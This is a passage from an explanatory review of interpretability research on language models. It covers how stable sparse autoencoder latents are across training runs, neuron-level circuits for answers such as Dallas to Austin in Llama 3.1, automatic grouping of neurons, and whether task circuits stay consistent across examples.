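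A threshold of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is strict enough to rule out chance matches, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also checked whether latents that match in direction activate on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 in two of their three settings.

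At least some of the unmatched latents are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would probably never have discovered the first latent.

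### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and differing only in random seed. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a close match. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in three quarters of the runs.

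Removing stable latents from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned pieces of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Many unstable latents seem to divide up the same small region in different ways. Together, the unstable latents from one run covered much the same part of the space as those from another. To test whether crowding could make individual latents unstable, the team created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but latents for the 20 crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small region is enough to cause instability,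 but not that crowding causes all the instability in GPT-2.

The choice of SAE also has a large effect:

| Method | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of $k$ at once. The methods that reconstruct GPT-2's activations best are the least stable here. A researcher who wants a reproducible list of latents might reasonably accept worse reconstruction.

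Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Raising $k$ made latents less stable in all three seed studies. The effect was largest for Lim and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. About 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$, but only 3% were at $k=256$, where most latents hardly ever activated.

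Lim and colleagues also found a test that takes less compute than retraining. Using six statistics from a single run, they could rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The most informative statistic was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded directions were the most reproducible, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on Pythia-410M, so in this case a finding about which latents to trust generalised across models even though the latents themselves differed.

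Some reports may overstate stability because the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started this way, and they suspect that this inflated an earlier result on matching latents between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another design, archetypal SAEs, to shared starting weights. It also presents a training change that made dictionaries of about 65,000 latents more similar across seeds.

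### Small dictionaries are much more stable

The 30% figure comes from a very large dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained TopK SAEs of three sizes on embeddings from a Gemini model, which represent each text as a single vector:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per text | Matched with a second seed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
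| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of latents that are matched falls, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856. Rosetta neurons follow a similar pattern in larger language models. The largest dictionary also had more active latents per text, which may partly explain its lower share.

Results from other small dictionaries are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues report a match rate of 94% for two dictionaries of 3,072 latents. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on sentences from a reasoning model. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents had a match, but so few latents can capture only very broad kinds of reasoning step.

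Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs recover real features from most to least common. A small dictionary finds the most common ones, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. They prove a version of this for activations that are exact sums of a few features. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

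Paulo and Belrose draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They regard an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model uses. The two views differ most over rare latents, where low overlap between training runs has two possible explanations. The SAE may have too few latents to represent all the rare features, so each run learns a different subset of real ones. Or the activations may have no natural division at that level of detail, so each run divides them differently. The evidence that latents reflect something in the model is much stronger for common ones.

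### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can also change what an existing latent means. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. In absorption, the broad latent remains but stops responding to inputs that a narrower latent now covers. Paulo and Belrose cite the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

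The pressure towards sparsity can cause both. Suppose a model represents a sentence about a dog as "pet" plus "dog", two perpendicular vectors of length 1. With a latent for each, the total activation is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41, so the L1 penalty is smaller. TopK has a similar effect, since one combined latent leaves room for another among the $k$ active latents. If the dictionary does the same for cats, it has latents for "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", but none that responds to all pets.

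Peng and colleagues followed a latent for words that begin with "a" through dictionaries of different sizes. The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated it:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents cover most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", so the label "starts with a" would fail for the broad latent on most of these words. The label would fit the broad latent in the smallest and largest dictionaries, and the largest also keeps the narrow latents. The dip in the broad latent's coverage also disappeared when the researchers let small dictionaries use as many active latents per text ($k$) as the largest. Splitting may therefore often come from setting $k$ too low, although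 this evidence covers only one family of features.

Even a stable latent may not be a basic unit. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. According to Paulo and Belrose, such a second SAE can break latents into more specific parts. In another test, adding latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had left out information.

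### One dictionary for several models

Matching separate dictionaries after training finds only part of what two models share. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemini and Nemotron embeddings, and about 11,000 latents (8%) had a match in the other dictionary with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. The matched latents include some for specific subjects, such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.

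Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered latents. During training, the models process the same text. The SAE puts their latent activations on a common scale, adds them up, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals for all the models. Half the time, it selects the latents using only one randomly chosen model's activations, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. Training also reduces the error in reconstructing the other models' activations from one model's latents.

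The shared dictionary reconstructed the models' activations well. With each model working alone, it explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs did on average. Adding a new model required training only that model's encoder and decoder. Hunyuan-1.8B, released after the dictionary was trained, did as well with the shared dictionary as with its own SAE.

Descriptions of what activates a latent often transferred between models too. In Ognev and colleagues' study, descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for clarity in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. But only 17% of the latents had such a description, so the result provides little evidence about the rest.

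The latents' effects transferred less well. The team scored each latent's role in processing the input and in shaping the output. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for the input role and 0.48 for the output role. In the examples tested, steering the same latent pushed all four models towards the same concept, but not identically. A description of what activates a latent is therefore safer to reuse across models than a claim about what the latent does.

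The models also agree partly because the training directly rewards agreement. The attached models are better evidence, because the dictionary was fixed before they were attached. However, all the models are small, and the tests used mostly English text and one depth in each network.

### Which problems return

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove two problems with neurons, because they can have more units than there are neurons and can find a feature whatever direction it lies in. But they don't guarantee that each unit has only one meaning. In a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. These had separate latents in the dictionary of 131,072.

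Labels for latents can be as misleading as labels for neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still get high scores, but few of the latents reappeared when the SAE was retrained with another seed.

In one respect, findings about latents are harder to generalise than findings about neurons. Everyone who studies the same copy of Llama 3 8B sees the same neurons, so others can easily check a finding about one of them. A finding about a latent also depends on the SAE's seed, size, training method and value of $k$, so another team can check it only by using the same SAE or finding a matching latent in its own. SAEs also miss part of the activations, about 11% of the variance in the TopK example above, while a neuron-by-neuron description has no such gap.

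## Tracing the neurons behind one answer in Llama 3.1

Most researchers who trace circuits in language models use SAE latents or similar learned units because they believe that neurons mix too many features to be useful. The strongest recent evidence for using neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested this belief and found that it depends partly on two avoidable choices in earlier studies: which numbers to treat as neurons and how to score each unit's importance.

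### Activation times gradient

Researchers can find the neurons that matter for an answer by ablating them one at a time, but this takes one run for every neuron at every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a 20-token question would need more than nine million runs. Attribution scores estimate each neuron's effect with less compute, and researchers can calculate them for all the neurons together.

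The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation rises. Suppose the output is the logit of "Austin". One neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2, so its score is 0.6. Another has an activation of 0.5 but a gradient of 2, so its score is 1.0 and it matters more. If researchers have a second sentence for comparison, they replace the activation with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences.

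This estimate is exact only if the output changes in proportion to the activation, and nonlinearities prevent that. Swish, the nonlinearity in Llama's neurons, multiplies its input $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. At $z = -1.28$, that number is 0.22 and the result is −0.28, the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is zero. The input's score is therefore −1.28 × 0 = 0, as if it had no effect, although raising the input to zero would change the result from −0.28 to 0.

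A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each needing its own backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. They compared this with RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one pass. RelP treats the multiplier 0.22 as a constant, so the gradient is 0.22 and the score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the full result. It also holds constant the divisor in each normalisation step and how strongly each head attends to each token. These changes affect the scores but not the model's outputs.

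RelP also corrects a double count in gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the same residual stream. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but activation times gradient gives the stream a score of 6 through each number, or 12 in total. RelP halves the total. Without this correction, the score for a path through ten MLP blocks would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times too large.

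*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares the method's scores with effects measured directly by replacing activations and running the model again. In eight models from four families, RelP's scores were closer to those effects than plain gradient scores were, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks.

However, RelP can't detect a neuron that works by changing something the method holds constant. It would give a score near zero to GPT-2's neuron 945, which works through the divisor. It would also miss how neuron 3594 turns off an attention head.

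### About 200 neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues first tested neurons on subject–verb agreement. For example, a model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has", and should still choose "have" if "cars" is changed to "car". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences per pattern to select the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. The measure $m$ was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

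To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with all the units at their averages. They then did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other units $\bar{C}$ alone:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

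Suppose the full model scores 4.5 and the fully ablated one 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 4.1, its faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 0.9, the completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Both tests are necessary because a model may have two sets of neurons that can each perform the task. Either set alone would then be faithful, but removing it would lower the model's score only a little.

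With RelP, about 200 neurons in the Llama 3.1 8B base model were enough for near-perfect results on both measures. The researchers count a neuron separately at each token, so for a five-word sentence they selected about 200 of 2.3 million candidates. Some neurons appear more than once, such as neuron 12056 in layer 19, which is among the most important at the noun, the preposition and the last word.

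The averages come from sentences of the same kind, so they contain whatever information those sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore account only for the choice between singular and plural, not for everything the model needs to continue the sentence.

### Why earlier circuits looked so much larger

Arora and colleagues built circuits from MLP activations taken just after the nonlinearity. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP output coordinates common in earlier work, at a similar level of faithfulness. The researchers attribute the difference to the activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

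Suppose one neuron encodes that the subject is plural, and its output weights spread this information evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. A circuit built from activations needs only that neuron to keep the information, while one built from output coordinates needs all 4,096 coordinates. The best 200 would keep only about 5% of the signal.

The scores fit this explanation. A few activations had very high scores and most had low ones, so a short list accounted for most of the effect. The important activations were also spread through the network's layers, whereas the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

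The choice of scoring method explains the rest of the difference between neurons and SAE latents. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents with integrated gradients, but the gap closed with RelP. Neurons were also competitive with latents in two Gemma 2 models, and making the SAE's dictionary four times larger did little to shrink its circuits. The results held in Llama when the researchers scored units without a comparison sentence, which matters because most text has no natural sentence to compare it with.

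This is good evidence that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of latents, at least for grammar. But even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret. One of the most important neurons in the agreement circuit, 11158 in layer 30, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another, 13476 in the same layer, is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages. These responses are loosely related to number and grammar, but a label such as "singular" would not predict them well.

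### From Dallas to Austin

In the main case study, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, although the question never mentions Texas. They traced the circuit from the sum of the five highest logits for the next token and kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of that sum.

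They then looked at the automatic descriptions that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had published for the model. By hand, they picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Supposed role | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Recognise the city | Yes |
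| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | Recognise "state" | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Recognise "capital" | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Represent the state that contains the city | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Make capital cities more likely | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Make "Austin" more likely | Yes |

In the supposed route, the Dallas neurons activate the Texas neurons, and the word "capital" activates the "say a capital" neurons, which favour capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" neurons then together activate the "say Austin" neurons in the last two layers.

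The researchers measure the connection between two neurons by estimating what share of the later neuron's activation comes from the earlier one, then multiplying that share by the later neuron's score. For example, suppose a Texas neuron has an activation of 2 and a score of 4 for the answer, and 1.5 of its activation comes from a Dallas neuron. The connection then has a strength of 1.5/2 × 4 = 3. In the agreement experiment, keeping about a tenth of the possible connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons gave a faithfulness above 80%.

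The circuit doesn't include attention heads as units, although the model needs them to carry information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. RelP accounts for the information the heads carry but treats which tokens they attend to as fixed, so the circuit doesn't show how the model finds the word "Dallas" in the question.

The researchers tested each group's supposed role by steering, which meant multiplying the group's activations by one chosen factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. This would be expected if the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital. If it had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, there would be no obvious reason for it to name another capital.

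The state group is the exception. Its neurons had high attribution scores and suitable descriptions, but steering them did not change the top answer. The word "state" may be unnecessary here, since "capital" and "Dallas" already suggest Austin. Other neurons could also have compensated. Either way, a high attribution score and a suitable description were not enough to predict an effect on the answer.

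### One neuron across 50 questions

A circuit for one question may not apply to any other, so Arora and colleagues also steered neuron 8079 in layer 23, the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, on 50 questions of the same type. This is the neuron from the steering example described earlier. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals.

In most of the questions, changing this one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas" in the Dallas example. The model can therefore still identify the right state when the step from state to capital fails. Single neurons rarely have such a clear effect, and Huang and colleagues found none that did in their tests on GPT-2 XL.

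The researchers found the neuron using one question and tested it on many, so this is evidence that its effect generalises, at least among similar questions about US states. The neuron's exact role is unclear. It might help to retrieve the capital of a given state, or it might just favour capital cities over state names in the answer. In either case, suppressing the neuron would produce "Texas".

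### The same steps in different units

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 in another company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders instead of neurons. These are relatives of SAEs whose learned units replace the computation of the MLP blocks. In another example with learned features, on Neuronpedia, suppressing the "capital" step also changes the answer from Austin to Texas.

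The sequence of steps carried over between these studies, although no neuron number or latent could. A researcher who knew the result for Claude could have correctly predicted that Llama would represent Texas as a step towards answering Austin, and that blocking the capital step would make it give the name of the state, but not which neurons to change.

The match is less striking than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the categories before they sorted the neurons. With 257 neurons to choose from, they could probably have found a few to fit each category even if the categories described the model poorly. The steering results are better evidence, because they couldn't choose how the model would respond. But they chose the multiplier for each group, and a multiplier of −4 takes a neuron well outside its normal range.

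The names of the groups are also more specific than what the neurons respond to. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The names describe what the neurons seem to do in this question, but they would often be wrong as general labels.

### What the hand-picked circuit leaves out

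The 23 chosen neurons are 9% of the 257 in the traced circuit. The other 234 also passed the threshold, but the six groups don't explain what they do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also report faithfulness and completeness only for the agreement sentences, so it is unclear how well the 23 neurons alone would reproduce the model's answer to the Dallas question.

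Selecting neurons by their descriptions favours those that are easy to describe and can miss a neuron's role completely. In a test with 10,000 addition problems, neuron 10436 in layer 28 mattered almost only when the sum ended in 7. When one problem with such a sum and one without were picked at random, the neuron had a higher score 99% of the time for the problem whose sum ended in 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents or history. These years also end in 7, but the description gives no hint that the neuron helps with addition.

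Another neuron matters when the sum ends in 1, but its description mentions the word "and" before lists. For the agreement task, the researchers found from the examples that neuron 4140 in layer 17 is positive on plural nouns in several languages. The automatic description of its positive activations mentions words for qualities or categories, while the one for its negative activations mentions a plural suffix. Someone who relied on these descriptions would probably expect the neuron to be negative on plural nouns.

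Before drawing their circuits, Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand. They considered these neurons uninformative about any particular task because they were active in every dataset and at many tokens. One of their experiments casts doubt on this. In it, the model filled in a user's gender on a form after the user had shared a fact about themselves. Six of the 12 neurons had average scores of about 6% to 14%, far above the usual threshold of 0.5%, and the scores were nearly always lower when the answer was "non-binary" than when it was "male" or "female". This could reflect a general difference between the prompts rather than anything about gender, but a neuron that is always active can still contribute differently to different answers.

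### Automating the selection

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the manual work with an automatic procedure. For each neuron in a circuit, the procedure records how much of the activation comes from each word of the prompt, and how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from each likely answer. The second measurement separates neurons that favour "Austin" from those that favour "Texas", which the sum of the five logits can't do.

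ADAG then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. If two neurons have a similarity of $a$ for their inputs and $b$ for their effects, their overall similarity is

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

with any negative value first set to zero. At 0.9 and 0.6, the result is 0.72. If the neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects, $b$ becomes zero and so does $S$. This keeps neurons that would cancel each other out in separate groups. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. Averaged over the prompts in a dataset, the measure also makes it possible to group neurons by their behaviour on many questions instead of one.

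Language models describe the groups, much as GPT-4 described single neurons in GPT-2. On eight groups that people had picked by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs predicted the measurements about as well as an expert's did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). The automatic descriptions of effects on the answer did better than the expert's (0.81 and 0.65). The automatic figures come from the best of 20 attempts, which gives them an advantage. The eight groups are the six above plus "location" and "say a location", which shows that people can divide the same circuit in more than one way.

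ADAG recovered much of the Dallas circuit without anyone choosing neurons. Normally, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero hardly changed this, but a few had large effects. The table gives the top answer after ablation for three questions:

| Group set to zero | Correct answer: Austin | Correct answer: Sacramento | Correct answer: Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
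| Capital city first token | Texas (93.4%) | California (87.1%) | Georgia (96.5%) |
| The group for the place in question | Austin (52.7%) | Sacramento (89.1%) | Georgia (75.8%) |
| State name bias | Austin (94.1%) | Sacramento (74.2%) | Atlanta (43.6%) |

The first row shows the same result as for neuron 8079, this time with a group that ADAG found automatically. The second row is less consistent. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Oklahoma" rose to 22% and "Atlanta" to 12%, as one would expect if the model had lost some of its information about the state, but removing the corresponding group for Los Angeles and California made little difference.

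The Atlanta question is unusual because the model seems to get it wrong even without steering. Ablations with little effect left "Georgia" at about 63% probability and "Atlanta" at about 34%. Setting the "state name bias" group to zero made "Atlanta" the top answer. The group's label fits this change, but it doesn't explain why the same ablation made the correct answer less likely in the Sacramento question.

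*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler approach that gives descriptions of the units to a language model and asks it to group them. This approach found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. The need to sort units by hand is therefore no longer a serious obstacle, at least for a task that researchers already understand well. ADAG still requires someone to choose the number of groups, and its labels can vary. One group is labelled "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in another.

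Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a user in a rush has forgotten which of five pills to take and complains that earlier advice was "ridiculous". Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. However, switching off the 13 neurons also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent.

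Other labels in the same experiment would have led to the wrong prediction. Switching off the group labelled "medication safety deflection" produced no harmful advice in 50 answers, although the label might suggest that harmful advice would become more common. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share of harmful answers to 56%, when it should have lowered it if the label were right.

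## Whether the neurons behind a task stay the same

Changing neuron 8079 altered Llama 3.1's answers to most of 50 similar questions about state capitals. But most circuits contain hundreds of neurons, and those used for one question may differ from those used for the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two criteria to measure how much circuits differ. A task's circuit is consistent if mostly the same units appear across examples of the task. It is specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

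### Measuring consistency and specificity

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers |
| Boolean Logic | Work out whether an expression such as "true and (false or true)" is true |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben met before Anna gave the ticket to" with the right name |
| CopyColors | Read which object has which colour, then choose one object's colour from lettered options |
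| ARC Easy | Answer multiple-choice science questions from school exams |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder questions of the same type |

The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to measure accuracy. They paired every example with an altered version with a different answer, and used the difference in activations to score each unit's contribution to the right answer. The 10% of units with the highest scores formed that example's circuit.

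They did this both with neurons and with components, which are whole attention heads or whole MLP blocks. These models have 229,376 to 350,208 neurons and 234 to 1,188 components.

If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, and $S_P$ is the set of units that appear in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ circuits, then

$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Here are four made-up circuits of three neurons each, with $P$ set to 50%:

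| Example | Circuit | Neurons found in at least two circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B | 2/3 |
| 2 | A, B, D | A, B | 2/3 |
| 3 | A, E, F | A | 1/3 |
| 4 | A, G, H | A | 1/3 |

Average reuse is 50%. If a neuron had to appear in three of the four circuits to count as reused, only neuron A would qualify and reuse would fall to 33%.

To measure specificity, the researchers set a task's shared units $S_P$ to zero. Let $D_{A,B}$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task $A$ loses when they do this to task $B$'s units. The specificity gap is

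$$\text{gap}_A = D_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A} D_{A,B}$$

If the score on Addition falls by 80 points without its own units, and by an average of 50 points without those of the other five tasks, the gap for Addition is 30 points.

### Stable components, changing neurons

Li and Subramani scored the units with two methods. EAP-IG is based on integrated gradients, and RelP is the faster method used to trace the Dallas circuit. The table uses units that appear in at least half of a task's examples:

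| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The important components vary little from one example to the next or from one task to another. Neurons distinguish the tasks far better, but more than 95% of a typical example's circuit consists of neurons that are absent from the circuits of most other examples of the same task. A list of neurons can therefore help to tell addition from science questions without giving a stable description of how the model adds. When the researchers raised the threshold from half of the examples to 85%, almost no neurons met it. The contrast between components and neurons remained when they set units to their average activation instead of zero.

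Components stay similar across tasks partly because there are few to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits of 24 components consist almost entirely of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. Removing nearly every MLP block would also ruin a model's performance on almost any task. These facts about MLP blocks can't explain the whole result, because components were no more task-specific in the Llama models, whose circuits consist mostly of attention heads.

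The low figure for neurons also depends on the size of the circuits. The top 10% is at least 22,900 neurons per example, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement. Many of those neurons probably contribute very little, so small changes in their scores can move them in or out of the top 10%. Li and Subramani also tried the top 1%, and neurons were still far less consistent than components. But even the top 1% is more than ten times the size of the agreement circuit, so reuse might be higher in circuits that small.

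The few neurons that do recur can strongly affect accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, only about 170 neurons appeared in at least half of the ARC Challenge circuits, but setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy on that task by more than half. Across all tasks and models, removing the recurring neurons took away about 50% more of the model's normal accuracy than removing the same number of random neurons.

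The neurons are only relatively specific to their tasks. When another task's neurons were removed, Gemma 2 2B still lost an average of 26% to 31% of its accuracy on Addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Li and Subramani also report that different tasks' lists of neurons hardly overlap, apart from those for the two ARC tasks, but their measure of overlap is misleading when the lists differ in size. It divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The CopyColors list for Gemma 2 2B has about 6,900 neurons, so even if it contained all 170 of the ARC Challenge neurons, the overlap would be only 0.025. The effects of removing neurons are better evidence that the neurons are specific.

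### SAE latents and the IOI exception

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 SAE latents in place of neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the difference between latents and neurons came from Addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were almost the same, at 28.3% of normal accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. The lists of latents were much shorter, averaging 226 per task compared with 2,242 for neurons. Using SAEs with four times as many latents did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks they checked.

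Two tasks do not fit the general pattern. One is Boolean Logic, where removing the recurring neurons had little effect. This is unsurprising in Gemma 2 2B, which got only 51% of the answers right before the removal, about what guessing would achieve (50%).

IOI is more informative because all five models solved it perfectly or almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy unchanged. Results for latents in Gemma 2 2B may explain this. The model still got every answer right without the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples, but removing each example's own top latents made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, which hardly changes, while the latents that select the name differ from example to example. A search for recurring units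 would therefore find the ones that matter least for choosing the answer.

### Two scoring methods, two lists

The scoring methods EAP-IG and RelP often identify different units as important. For the same task and model, their lists of neurons had an average overlap of 0.16. Two lists of 1,000 neurons with that overlap have about 276 in common. In this experiment, changing the scoring method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. The overlap between the two methods' component circuits was 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

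Removing either list of neurons did about the same damage. Most of that damage may come from removing the neurons that appear on both lists. Alternatively, the task may depend on many more neurons than either method selects, so that removing either of two quite different selections can disrupt it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a claim about "the neurons behind a task" should specify the scoring method.

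Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a more basic source of variation in the inputs themselves. They studied connections between components, and in GPT-2 Small they measured many of the connections' effects exactly instead of estimating them. These effects still varied between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. With EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

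Variation of this size can make a useful neuron look inconsistent. Suppose a neuron's score averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cutoff for the top 10% is 1.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the neuron helps on about 98% of examples but reaches the top 10% on only 34%, so it would not count as a recurring neuron.

Méloux and colleagues also drew 100 new datasets at random from their existing examples and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. The researchers warn that this instability does not prove that a task has many equally valid circuits, since some of it may come from small samples and inexact scores. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap between resampled versions is above 0.8.

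### Why the list might really change

A model may also use different neurons for different examples of the same task. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four language models and found neurons that each apply a narrow rule. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. The model reaches the exact answer by adding up the effects of many such neurons. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of its performance on each operation, and roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the other three.

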